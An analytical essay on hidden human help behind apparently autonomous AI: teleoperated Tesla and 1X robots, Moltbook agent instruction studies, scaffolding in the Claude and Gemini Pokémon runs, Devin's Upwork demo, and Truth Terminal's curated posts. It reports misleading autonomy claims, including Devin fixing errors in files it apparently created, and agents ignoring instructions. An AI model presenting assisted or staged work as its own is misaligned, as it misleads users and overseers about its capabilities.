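A hidden player can control a machine from outside it. A chess master in another room operated Mephisto, a chess-playing figure first shown in London in 1878, through mechanical and electrical connections. Teleoperation, the remote control of a machine by a person, now works over the internet. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset and move the robot's arms by moving their own.

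At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots poured drinks, played games and chatted with guests. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told the crowd that the robots would walk among them, but did not explain how much human help they would have. Evidence of that help emerged within hours. One robot told a guest that a human was assisting it, and the technology commentator Robert Scoble relayed an engineer's explanation that AI handled the walking. A Morgan Stanley analyst concluded that the robots relied on teleoperation. People therefore appear to have supplied the conversation and many of the gestures, while software handled the walking.

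The speed of the Tesla robots' replies was suspicious. *The Verge* pointed out that they answered immediately, with matching gestures and different voices, which was more than voice assistants could usually do in 2024. Tesla didn't try very hard to hide the human operators, and guests who asked could get a fairly honest answer, but people who saw only a ten-second clip online couldn't ask.

In a widely shared video from a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot knocks over some water bottles, raises both hands to its head as if pulling off a headset, and falls backwards. Many viewers concluded that its operator had taken off the headset without disconnecting. That is the most likely explanation, but the video alone can't rule out that the robot learned the gesture from recordings of teleoperators.

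The robotics company 1X was more open about NEO, a household robot that it offered for $20,000 in October 2025, with deliveries planned for 2026. For chores NEO can't yet do, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee sees through its cameras and controls it. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before the launch, a person operated it for every task she saw, and loading three items into a dishwasher took about five minutes. The operator stands in for the robot's software, and the recording helps train that software for later chores. This resembles Kelley's calendar study, except that NEO's owners pay, let a stranger see inside their homes, and know that a person is operating the robot.

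In January 2026, 1X announced a model that predicts video of a task and turns the prediction into movements, which it said would let NEO attempt chores without teleoperated examples of each one. The same month, Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't doing significant work in Tesla's factories. Both companies were trying to reduce the need for operators, so a video of either robot needs a date and a statement of who was controlling it. Any description of the robot as autonomous should also specify which part of the task it did by itself, since a robot may balance on its own while a person moves its hands.

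### How to detect a hidden operator

Response time is the easiest thing for an outsider to measure, but it only helps if the tester knows how long a person and a machine would each take. People are slow at writing apps but quick at small talk. Software can also cause delays. Amazon wrote in 2024 that it was developing algorithms to deliver receipts faster, so a late receipt from one of its shops didn't show that a person was checking the video. Repeated tests are more informative than a single one. If replies slow down when many customers arrive at once, or on a public holiday in the country where the contractors live, people are probably involved.

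Errors are harder to interpret. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a real chess machine would always win, so the Turk, which sometimes lost, must have had a person inside. He was right about the person, but his reasoning was flawed because machines, including language models, also make mistakes. The type of mistake can still help distinguish a person from a machine. A worker typing from a transcript might leave out an item near the end of a long order, while a bot of the kind Nate built would tend to fail on every order from a shop that had just redesigned its website.

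The engineer Robert Willis found a better method in 1821, when he noticed that the number of moves the Turk made bore no relation to how far its clockwork had been wound. If the clockwork had been choosing the moves, more moves would have used up more winding. An auditor today could similarly compare a company's computing costs with the number of orders its AI supposedly handled. If orders and payments to contractors both double while computing costs stay flat, the contractors are probably doing the work.

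Staffing records can reveal hidden operators if they include what people did. When Schlumberger died of yellow fever in Havana in 1838, Mälzel had nobody to operate his chess machine. But a headcount alone can mislead, as it did with Builder.ai. The company had hundreds of developers, but they weren't impersonating its chatbot, Natasha. Task logs would have shown whether engineers were answering as the chatbot or building clients' apps.

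Court and regulatory filings provide the strongest evidence in these cases because investigators can obtain private messages and internal figures. The Slack message about Nate's automation rate is more informative than test purchases. But filings arrive late. The charges against Saniger came almost three years after the press first questioned his app and more than two years after the app closed. A complaint also presents only one side's case, and a settled order like Presto's has not been tested at trial.

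Public agents rarely leave that kind of record, because a person can post by hand as an agent on Moltbook without a call centre or payroll. Inspecting an agent's files has the same weakness as looking inside the Turk before a game. The files may be genuine, but a person may still do the work after the inspection ends. Some developers therefore run agents on sealed hardware that can prove which program is running.

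## Instructions written in advance by owners and platforms

An operator can also shape an agent's behaviour before a run and then leave it alone. Researchers at Columbia University wrote a persona file for an agent called Oracle, which spent a week on Moltbook in spring 2026. The file contained the words "Cryptic. Calm. Slightly eerie" and instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions. Oracle's posts and comments averaged nine words, and it never asked a question. Readers who had not seen the file could easily have decided that Oracle had developed an aloof personality.

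*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), by Wilson, Dang and colleagues, describes an experiment with thirteen OpenClaw agents, including Oracle and Explainer. The two ran on the same model, but Explainer's instruction file called for explaining every idea fully, and it averaged 261 words. Contrarian, whose file praised disagreement, used a phrase such as "however" or "I disagree" about once every three sentences, compared with about once every nine for an agent with OpenClaw's default file.

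Wilson and colleagues tested each file on only one agent, and their scheduled prompt reminded these agents to follow SOUL.md, which probably strengthened its effect. They also stopped the agents from editing the file, to avoid the kind of personality drift they associate with MJ Rathbun. Even so, a difference as large as 9 versus 261 words is very unlikely to be due to chance. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes agents on Moltbook as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, though it adds that some operators probably give their agents far more freedom than others do.

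### The checklist that Moltbook serves

A persona file affects one agent, but Moltbook's checklist reaches every agent that fetches it during a heartbeat. Each agent first checks whether enough time has passed since its last visit, then downloads the current version and works through it.

Wilson and colleagues wrote their own seven-step checklist for their experiment. The agent answers comments on its own posts, then reads Moltbook's 25 newest posts and finds three that interest it. It comments on them, solving a short arithmetic puzzle each time so that Moltbook will display the comment. It upvotes what it finds interesting, follows agents it has upvoted several times, writes a post if it has something to say, and records the time of its visit.

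The model still picks the three posts and writes the comments, so the results differ from one agent to the next. But when one of these agents leaves a friendly comment for a stranger, it is following the checklist's requirement to comment rather than being spontaneously sociable.

### Six changes to the instructions

Moltbook rewrote its instructions several times in early 2026, which let Zerhoudi and colleagues study their effect. They collected 1,312,238 posts, 6.7 million comments and more than 120,000 agent profiles, covering the 40 days up to 9 March. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, held 41 dated copies of Moltbook's skill file, heartbeat checklist and rules file. They compared consecutive copies and found six changes they could treat as natural experiments. They measured activity for seven days before and after each change, except the last, for which they had only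 four days of data afterward.

| Date (2026) | Change | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, at least 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds |
| 8 February | First-day limit of 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | New agents' first-day actions fell 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0 |
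| 14 February | Ban on crypto promotion in the main forum | Crypto posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
| 25 February | Arithmetic puzzle for new posts; looser rules on following | Daily posts rose 160%; the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned checklist that discouraged routine posting | Daily posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour immediately, while general guidance has little effect. However, a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of a new instruction from the effects of other changes in the same fortnight, and much else was changing on Moltbook. For example, according to Li, a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours on the day of the first instruction change.

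The 88% fall doesn't fit the new limits well. If "actions" means posts plus comments, as it does elsewhere in the paper, new agents' first-day comments fell from about 29 to fewer than one. A limit of 20 comments can't explain a drop that large. New agents also averaged 3.57 posts, above the limit of three.

Comments were collapsing across the whole site at the time, from a peak of 2.2 million in one day in early February to under 10,000 around 11 February. Older agents, which the first-day limits didn't cover, must have cut back too. Comparing new agents with older ones over the same days would give a better estimate of the limits' effect. If Moltbook's server rejected excess actions, part of the fall would be due to software blocking the agents rather than agents following instructions.

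The crypto figure has a similar problem. Crypto posts fell by 83%, but their share of the main forum only fell from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that other posts there, which the ban didn't cover, fell by about 79%. Most of the drop therefore looks like a general decline after a burst of posting on 11 and 12 February. The crypto share later fell to 15.1% in the week before 25 February, so the ban may have worked more slowly than the 83% figure suggests, but the share then rebounded to 53.1%.

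On 25 February, Moltbook introduced the puzzle and loosened its rules on following in the same update. Daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, but comparing the two weeks can't show which change, if either, caused the increase.

The redesign came in the middle of that surge. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the 48% fall to a new line, "Do NOT post just because it's been a while." The line may well have helped, but agents were still posting more than they had before 25 February, so part of the fall could be the surge ending. The redesign's date is also approximate, because the archive first captured the new checklist on 5 March.

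These comparisons support the general claim that Moltbook's owner could change the behaviour of thousands of agents by editing a file or a rule, but they don't give reliable estimates of how much each edit mattered. Moltbook could get such estimates by giving a random half of its agents the old checklist and the rest the new one.

### Advice and explicit steps

Zerhoudi and colleagues also report that agents ignored advice until it became an explicit step in the checklist. Their main example is upvoting, which Moltbook's skill file had long encouraged for good contributions. The checklist had no step for it, and 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. After the redesigned checklist told agents to upvote every post or comment they genuinely enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose by 10.7%.

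This pattern is to be expected because the agent fetches the checklist on every visit, which puts the text in the model's prompt when it acts. The agent may have read the advice in the skill file only once, when it joined. Models also tend to work through a numbered list item by item, whereas a remark that upvoting is helpful leaves the timing open.

But the evidence is too weak to establish this conclusion. The 10.7% rise is relative, as the share went from 4.4% to 4.8%. The share of *posts* with upvotes fell slightly. The redesign also made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. And the line that Zerhoudi and colleagues credit with halving the number of posts reads more like advice than a step. Four days may have been too short for some of these effects to appear. For now, the importance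 of explicit steps is a plausible hypothesis supported by one small result.

Agents may also copy examples in the instructions. In all 41 archived copies, every sample command for creating a post used the main forum, "general", and 63.4% of all posts ended up there. But automated crypto-minting messages made up nearly two-thirds of the forum's posts, so copying may not explain its large share. The forum's other posts made up about 23% of all posts on the site.

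### Topics that Moltbook suggested

Moltbook's skill file also suggested that agents describe a job they had done that day for their operator (whom the file called "your human"), ask for help with a difficult problem, or start a conversation about what being an AI is like. An agent shown in a screenshot reflecting on its existence could therefore have been following the site's suggestion.

Li searched 226,938 posts for phrases that matched these suggestions, such as "helped my human", "need advice" and "being an AI". He found them in 5,585 posts, or 2.46%. More than half of the matches concerned AI life. The matching posts averaged 38.16 upvotes, compared with 7.74 for the rest.

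The 2.46% figure depends heavily on the choice of phrases. An agent can follow a suggestion without using its wording, and an agent that never saw the suggestions can still write that it is "stuck on" something. Li also found that "my human" and its variants appeared in 17.2% of content before the site went offline, and he attributes that to Moltbook's suggestions too. But OpenClaw may be another source, since the default AGENTS.md that Wilson and colleagues reproduce also calls the user "your human".

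The upvote gap doesn't show that the suggestions made posts better. Over half of the other posts contained promotional material, compared with 16.6% of the matching ones, so Li was largely comparing conversation with advertising. A few very popular posts can also raise the average when most posts get hardly any votes. Still, if a visitor sorted Moltbook by popularity, probably far more than 2.46% of the posts they saw would have been on these suggested topics.

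### How far agents resemble their operators

Operators' private instructions are harder to study than the platform's public ones. Luo and colleagues studied them indirectly by comparing 10,659 agents with their operators' X accounts. For each of the 43 features, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the agents rank in exactly the same order as their operators, for example from most to least talk of crypto, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for 37 features.

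The correlations are small. The largest were 0.174 for the use of capital letters and 0.166 for crypto vocabulary, and the median across all 43 features was 0.067. Squaring the correlations shows that the operators' ranks account for about 3% of the variation in the agents' ranks for capital letters, and less than half of one per cent for the median feature. The true resemblance may be stronger, because Luo and colleagues had at most ten X posts per operator, and at least half of the agents had written only one or two posts.

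Luo and colleagues randomly reassigned agents to operators 10,000 times, and the real pairs were more alike than the shuffled ones on all 37 features. A shared interest in AI and crypto among Moltbook's early users therefore can't explain the resemblance between agents and their operators.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents rarely inherit their creators' identity, which seems to contradict this finding. They compared profile descriptions rather than posts and found only 1.9% overlap between operators and agents, but at least 71% of the operators had no description on X. Both results can be true, because a tendency can exist across thousands of pairs and still be too weak to notice in any one of them.

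#### Where the resemblance could come from

Luo and colleagues favour everyday conversation between agent and operator as the explanation. They also consider three others: the agent's public bio, the operator's private files, and a hidden feed of X posts from Moltbook to the agent.

They argue that the bio doesn't explain the resemblance because agents without one show it too. Among roughly 5,300 agents with no bio, 33 of the 37 correlations remained significant, and the median was slightly higher, at 0.074. However, an agent normally generates its own bio when it registers, so a blank bio is weak evidence of what the operator wrote elsewhere.

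A hidden feed of operators' X posts is unlikely. Moltbook's privacy policy mentions access to an operator's username, display name, picture and email address on X, but not to their posts.

Private files are much harder to rule out. Luo and colleagues found that pairs who were alike in one respect, such as emotional tone, also tended to be alike in others, such as style. They argue that operators who configured traits one at a time wouldn't produce this pattern. That is reasonable, but an operator who told the agent to write like them would produce it. Luo and colleagues accept that a single comprehensive configuration is possible, and call their conclusion "one of consistency, not proof".

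They also found private information in public posts. A language model flagged 34.6% of the agents for publishing at least one personal detail about their operator that wasn't in the bio, most often about work. People checked a sample of the flagged posts and found that 12% had been flagged by mistake. Some of the details may also be invented.

This shows that agents draw on private context, but not which kind. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) describes OpenClaw's USER.md, which has space for the operator's name, pronouns, time zone and interests. An operator who fills in that file on the first day helps shape the agent's later posts, perhaps without thinking of it as an instruction.

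The agents could also have influenced their operators' X posts. Luo and colleagues argue that this can't have happened because the posts came first, but they collected each operator's most recent posts up to 7 February, including any from after the agent joined Moltbook. An operator who spent that week posting about their agent's activity would have come to resemble it. They removed the standard verification posts, and most of the correlations remained when they excluded accounts that looked human-run, but neither step addresses this problem. Restricting the comparison to X posts from before the agent joined would address it.

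### Separating instructions from defaults

An agent's behaviour may also come from the model's defaults, what it tends to produce without specific guidance. Zerhoudi and colleagues call a behaviour instruction-driven if it shifts when the instructions change, and model-driven if it persists through all six changes. They classify posting volume and upvoting as instruction-driven. The model-driven behaviours include the agents' flattering tone, their uniform vocabulary and the fact that 62% of their bios describe something related to AI or technology.

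The test is better at identifying behaviour driven by instructions than behaviour driven by the model, because a behaviour may persist only because none of the six changes addressed it. For example, Zerhoudi and colleagues list agents' failure to return to threads they started as model-driven, but elsewhere they attribute it to the checklist, which for most of the period had no step for checking replies.

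Wilson and colleagues ran a more informative, controlled experiment in which four agents had the same files but different models. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 216 words per contribution and GPT-5.4 averaged 96. GPT-5.4 also never asked a question, although nothing in its files forbade it. These differences plausibly reflect the models' defaults. The range across models was narrower than the one between the Oracle and Explainer personas, but the researchers wrote those two to be opposites, so the comparison doesn't establish that persona files generally matter more than models.

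Instructions can also fail. Wilson and colleagues told an agent called Ghost to be cautious, to avoid joining new communities without careful thought and to do nothing when in doubt. It posted in eleven communities, more than any of the other twelve agents. The researchers suggest that wiping its memory after each session kept it from settling in any community, but with a single agent this could also be chance. Finding an instruction in a file therefore doesn't prove that it caused the agent's behaviour. The behaviour must also match the instruction and, ideally, stop when the instruction is removed.

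Observers can easily mistake the influence of a software template for an operator's wishes or a model's nature. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that no OpenClaw configuration file requires operators to specify what content the agent should prefer. Many operators may leave the defaults in place, including a standard SOUL.md that encourages the agent to have opinions and to find things amusing or boring. The file opens by telling the agent that it is not a chatbot and adds, "You're becoming someone." An operator who never edits the file can truthfully say they wrote nothing about identity or selfhood, but the agent still reads that line at the start of every session.

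## Repairs, hints and custom tools added during a run

An operator can change an agent's results without changing its instructions, by stepping in when it gets stuck. Suppose an agent that books train tickets keeps failing at a pop-up calendar. The operator writes a small tool that fills in dates and restarts the agent, which then books the ticket. The agent chose the train, the seat and the fare itself, but the run now tests whether it can book a ticket with help from somebody who watches for failures and fixes them, rather than whether it can book one on an unfamiliar website alone.

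An operator who makes repairs, gives hints or adds custom tools during a run can be doing a large part of the work. Much of the difficulty of a long task is noticing that something has gone wrong, working out why and finding a way around it. If the operator does this, a log of the agent's actions may look as if the agent never had the problem.

### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

The best-known examples are two 2025 livestreams on Twitch in which language models played nearly identical Pokémon games from the 1990s. Claude played Pokémon Red, and Google's Gemini played Pokémon Blue. In both games, the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles, trains creatures to fight and wins eight badges before facing the final opponents, the Elite Four.

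David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran Claude's stream. It inspired Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, to start Gemini's. When *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the two, Gemini had got further in about 68,000 actions than Claude had in about 215,000. But the two models had different "harnesses", or scaffolding, as Logan Kilpatrick of Google acknowledged when he promoted Gemini's progress.

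Anthropic said Claude's early setup consisted of basic memory, screen pixels, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Gemini had considerably more help, including two specialist sub-agents described in The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*.

| | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with less detailed labels | Screenshot with detailed text labels, plus text from the game's memory |
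| Map | No text minimap | A minimap written out as text |
| Navigation | A function for moving around the screen | A "Pathfinder" sub-agent for difficult routes |
| Puzzles | No specialist reported | A "Boulder Puzzle Strategist" sub-agent |
| Memory | Basic notes | A summary of earlier messages about every 100 actions |

The extra text mattered because both models were bad at reading the screen. *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's paper, in which the company conceded that Gemini struggled to work directly from the screen image, despite its excellent scores on tests of real-world vision. The scaffolding therefore extracted text from the game's memory and put it in the prompt, which made the game much more like a text adventure. Gemini's progress was decent evidence that it could plan from a written description, but not that it could play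 by sight.

It was also poor evidence that Gemini was the better model, because the two streams covered only two of the four combinations of model and scaffolding. A fair comparison would have run each combination several times.

### What the developer counted as a hint

Zhang kept changing Gemini's scaffolding during its first run. He wrote on his Twitch page that frequent help from the developer wasn't cheating, because the project was still in development.

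In comments quoted in BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*, Zhang said he limited his help to changes that improved Gemini's general reasoning and decision-making, and gave no walkthroughs or instructions for particular places, such as the cave at Mt. Moon. He said the closest he came to an exception was telling Gemini that it had to talk to a certain enemy twice to get the Lift Key, an item it needed. He considered the need to talk twice a bug, which a later edition of the game fixed.

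Zhang was open about all this, and the limit is sensible, but it allows a lot of help. The Decoder reports that he restricted Gemini's use of escape items, which take the player straight out of a cave. This ruled out a bad choice without telling Gemini which way to walk. Over many revisions, the prompts also came to include advice such as using Surf, the move for crossing water, on long routes with water partway along. The boulder specialist was another copy of Gemini with a narrower prompt, so it had to work out each solution itself, but a person had decided that boulder puzzles needed a specialist.

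Counting hints doesn't measure their effect either. The Lift Key hint counts as only one, but a player who never thinks of talking to that enemy again could wander the same building for days. To find out how much the hint helped, Zhang would have had to restore a saved game from before he gave it and see how long Gemini took without it.

TechRadar's *Google's Gemini AI Is now a Pokémon Master* described the run as "some light developer intervention, but mostly on its own". That fairly describes who pressed the buttons, but it understates how much of the problem-solving Zhang did by deciding which tools Gemini needed.

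### The second run and later models

The first run took more than 800 hours, a figure PC Gamer used in the headline of *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon*. On 22 May 2025, Zhang restarted the game to coincide with the relaunch of Claude's stream with Claude 4. According to his project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he wiped Gemini's memory, kept the prompts and tools, and would intervene only if a limitation of the system left Gemini completely stuck. He warned that it might take weeks to be sure Gemini was stuck. DeepMind reported that the second run took 406.5 hours, about half as long as the first.

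The second run is much better evidence of unsupervised operation, because Zhang settled on the tools beforehand. Gemini started it with an empty memory, but the tools still reflected what Zhang had learned from watching it fail the first time. The shorter time doesn't show how much those tools helped, because two runs of the same agent can differ by luck.

Later models needed far less help. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5 completed a Pokémon game from screenshots alone, without maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game, whereas earlier Claude models had needed complex scaffolding. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* criticizes Anthropic for publishing no code, step count or number of attempts. The number of attempts is the most important omission, because finishing on the first try is much more impressive than finishing once in fifty tries. But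 the author, a Pokémon fan, reproduced the result with minimal home-made scaffolding, which makes it much more convincing.

The improvement is large, given that the best earlier models had completed only 0.48% of the games on VideoGameBench, where models play from raw screenshots in real time. Kilpatrick predicts in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick* that any advantage from scaffolding lasts roughly 12 months before models can do the same work themselves. He has an interest in selling models, but the Pokémon runs fit his prediction. The runs also mean that the help Gemini needed in 2025 is a bad guide to what an agent needs now.

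### Devin's freelance job

Operators can also help an agent by giving it a different task from the one they advertise. In March 2024, Cognition introduced Devin as the "first AI software engineer" and published a video called *Devin's Upwork Side Hustle*. According to Futurism's *Blame Devin*, the company claimed that Devin could "make money taking on messy tasks" on Upwork, a website where customers hire freelancers.

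The following month, Carl Brown, an experienced programmer with a YouTube channel called Internet of Bugs, published a detailed rebuttal. He compared what appeared on Devin's screen with the customer's request and the public code involved in the job. The customer had asked for instructions on setting up existing software, but Cognition had given Devin a different problem that involved writing code. The existing documentation explained the necessary steps.

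Brown also noticed that Devin was correcting errors in files that weren't in the customer's code. He concluded that Devin must have created both the files and the errors. TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* lists this among his criticisms, along with Devin's failure to complete the advertised job.

This is strong evidence because anyone could check the request and the code, but it doesn't show that a person secretly wrote Devin's code. Correcting one's own mistakes is an ordinary part of programming and a useful ability in an agent. The video was misleading because viewers could easily think that Devin was repairing the customer's software and had earned the fee.

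An independent team later tried Devin on 20 tasks and reported 14 failures, three successes and three inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. TweakTown's 85% failure rate evidently includes the inconclusive results, since the team itself recorded 70%. These tests used a very early coding agent, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do. Brown's method is still useful because a viewer judging this kind of demonstration needs the customer's request, the prompt the operator actually gave and the work the agent delivered.

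### One-time fixes and recurring oversight

An operator who reports every intervention still has to decide how to count them. Fei, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MatHarness* separating the operator's one-time repairs from the oversight that every run needs. They used MatHarness, a system of agents for computational materials research, to study how molecules on the surface of a copper–zinc catalyst affect where the zinc atoms sit. Over several weeks, the system made 13,679 tool calls and people intervened 16 times. The rules barred people from editing files directly or steering the agents off the record, so that the log would include every intervention.

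Fei and colleagues write the total as:

H = H_cap + H_run

H_cap counts one-time corrections that build capability by becoming reusable tools or rules. H_run counts acts of oversight during a run, such as setting the objective, changing the goal or approving a plan. In the copper–zinc study, H_cap was 4 and H_run was 12. The four corrections covered the choice of hardware, safeguards against stopping other people's jobs on shared machines, a calculation that kept restarting from a damaged file, and a rule for discarding certain results. The twelve acts of oversight were the original objective, two changes of goal, and nine approvals or decisions at points where the system needed one.

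Suppose an agent compiles a monthly sales report for a shop. The first report needs ten human interventions, and the fifth needs only one:

| Report | New fixes (H_cap) | Oversight (H_run) | Total (H) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fifth | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All five | 16 | 5 | 21 |

If the operator leaves out H_cap, the agent seems to need one intervention per report. That is a good estimate for the sixth report, but it omits 16 repairs, many of which another shop with different sales software might have to make again. If the operator leaves out H_run instead, the fifth report appears to involve no human help, even though somebody still decides each month what the report should cover. Publishing only the first month's total would also be misleading, because it would make the agent look much more dependent than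 it is now.

If the shop needs no more fixes, the average number of interventions over n reports is 1 + 16/n. The average is 4.2 after five reports and 1.16 after a hundred, and it never falls below 1.

The same calculation for MatHarness gives 12 + 4/n, assuming that every later study needs as much oversight as the first. Even if none of the four fixes needs repeating, the average only falls from 16 towards 12. Fei and colleagues are right that lumping the two kinds together exaggerates the long-term burden, but the exaggeration is modest in their own study because most of the interventions were of the kind they expect to continue.

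They also report that the four technical problems never recurred, but they have only one run. They have not yet shown that the fixes work in a different study.

The boundary between the two terms is also less clear than the formula suggests. One of the four "technical" fixes was a rule that excluded any result where a molecule shifted the zinc's energy by more than 0.5 electronvolts, which Fei and colleagues treated as a sign that the surface had rearranged itself. The rule removed eight of 25 comparisons from the main analysis. It may be good science, but it is a human judgement about what counts as evidence, and it will influence every later study that uses it without adding to H_run.

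Fei and colleagues give differing accounts of who repaired the damaged file. They list the repair among the human interventions and, in an appendix, call it a "one-time human diagnosis". In the main text, they credit MatHarness with tracing the fault and making the repair, as an example of the system recovering from failure. Humans and MatHarness may both have contributed, but readers need a log of who did what.

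The total of 16 also leaves out work that people did before the run. MatHarness came with skills based on human experts' knowledge, covering tasks such as building atomic models and diagnosing failed simulations. Similarly, H_run for the second Gemini run may have been close to zero, but only because Zhang had already done most of the capability building during the first run.

### Human steering of AI-written code

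People still commonly oversee individual runs, even at companies that build the models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. An engineer can steer a change without typing any code, for example by describing it in two sentences, rejecting the first attempt and accepting the second.

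Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved". It also found no significant overall speed-up in AI research and development.

The 88% figure is the share of changes with human involvement, so it doesn't measure how much work people did. A one-sentence correction counts the same as a day of rewriting. AI could possibly handle more than the other 12% alone, because engineers may steer changes out of caution or habit. A count of code changes would also miss the people who built the tools the AI uses.

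According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents, working on their own, complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They do better at checking training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Comparing these results with DeepMind's 12% can't show which company's agents are more independent, because OpenAI measured success on tasks and DeepMind measured how its staff work.

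### When scaffolding is a fair tool

Developers often defend scaffolding by pointing out that people use tools too. A person playing Pokémon may draw a map, keep notes or ask a friend for help, and few would say the friend had won the game. Engineers also monitor commercial software and fix its failures. If a company wants to know whether its booking agent can sell train tickets, it makes sense to test the agent with the tools and maintenance that customers will get.

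This defence works when the claim is about the model and its scaffolding together, and the operator discloses what the scaffolding does. It is weaker when the claim is about the model alone, or when one competitor has better tools than another. It also depends on what the test measures. Supplying the text on a game screen is reasonable in a test of planning but defeats the purpose of a test of vision.

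Credit for a tool also depends on who realised that the agent needed it, which is harder to judge. Zhang gave Gemini a pathfinder because he had noticed that it needed help navigating. Gemini reportedly wrote much of its own scaffolding code, but at its developer's request, so it deserves credit for the programming but not for identifying the problem. An agent would deserve credit for both if it kept getting lost, worked out why and built its own navigation tool.

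An operator who has repaired an agent during a run can still test it fairly afterwards by restarting the task and leaving the tools unchanged, as Zhang largely did. Trying the same tools on a new task would be a stricter test. For example, Zhang could have moved Gemini to a game he had never watched it play, where a general pathfinder might still have helped but advice about the Lift Key would have been useless.

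## Operators who select the output and audiences who prompt it

An operator who leaves an agent's files and tools alone can still shape its public image by choosing which outputs to publish. The best-documented example is Truth Terminal, a crude, joke-obsessed persona built by Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand. It began posting on X in June 2024, and by October its admirers were calling it the first AI millionaire. Some reports describe it as posting without human involvement, while others describe Ayrey as approving its posts.

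### The Infinite Backrooms

In March 2024, Ayrey set up an endless automated conversation between two copies of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model. He published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. *Terminal of Truth* (JW, 2024) describes the two models as free from human instructions, but Ayrey had prompted both. According to a March 2025 profile in Pirate Wires, he primed one with themes such as self-awareness and gave the other a prompt that took it out of its usual role as an assistant and had it simulate a computer.

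Ayrey said that about a third of the conversations converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers an explanation that doesn't require human steering. Claude has a slight bias towards talking about consciousness and bliss, which compounds when two copies keep building on each other's output.

In one conversation, the models invented a religion based on Goatse, an obscene shock image from the early web. Ayrey picked that conversation out of a very large archive and decided to write a mock research paper about it, listing Claude as co-author. Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* dates the paper to 20 April 2024.

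He then made a new model by fine-tuning the openly available Llama 70B, that is, training it further on a smaller collection of text. Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, puts the collection at about 500 megabytes. Accounts of its contents differ. Agnew mentions conversations with a modified Claude, JW the Backrooms dialogues, and Blockworks adds the paper.

Pirate Wires has the most detailed version. Ayrey wanted a clone of himself that could talk to Claude forever, so he used his own conversations as training data. Because of an error, his code oversampled the exchanges in which Claude had refused a request, and the resulting model talked like an attention-seeking teenage version of Ayrey. The profile dates this to July 2024, which can't be right, because Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* (2024) records the account's first post on 17 June.

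Truth Terminal's training explains much of its apparent personal obsession with Goatse, which it posted about for months. Ayrey traced this interest to the religion in the Backrooms. He had a lot of influence on the bot's personality, although it apparently didn't turn out as he intended.

### Who approved the posts

A language model can continue the same text in many ways because it normally chooses each word partly at random. An operator can generate several continuations, called branches, keep the best and generate more from there. Ayrey told Agnew that he selects branches, then works to "find the salient parts and create completions" until he reaches something novel. If he made posts this way, he approved them and also helped compose them, even though the model produced every word.

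The published accounts of Ayrey's role come from different months and disagree. Squiffs (*Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*) and Horowitz and Andreessen (*Truth Terminal*, 2024) emphasise the bot's independence, while Ettinger (*Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion…*) is more sceptical.

| Date | Source | How the X account worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July 2024 | Ayrey, quoted by Know Your Meme | "there's no unsupervised posting yet" |
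| October 2024 | Squiffs | AI controls the account entirely, though people still operate the project |
| Mid-October 2024 | Ettinger | Ayrey has the log-ins but says he doesn't post; he has deleted two posts and monitors the bot in real time |
| October 2024 | Blockworks | AI writes the posts and Ayrey approves them |
| 22 October 2024 | Horowitz and Andreessen | The bot generates its content independently |
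| March 2025 | Pirate Wires | Ayrey mentions "stuff that I don't let Truth Terminal tweet" |

Ayrey's own statements are the best evidence, and they are more consistent than they first appear. He could truthfully say he didn't post to the account if he only chose among drafts the model had written. The two deletions show little about how much he filtered the output, because they include only published posts and not any drafts he rejected.

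He may have loosened the arrangement between July and October. The word "yet" suggests that he planned to, and Ettinger describes him as monitoring the bot, which is less control than approving each post. But in March 2025 he was still withholding some posts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bot had been running its own account all along.

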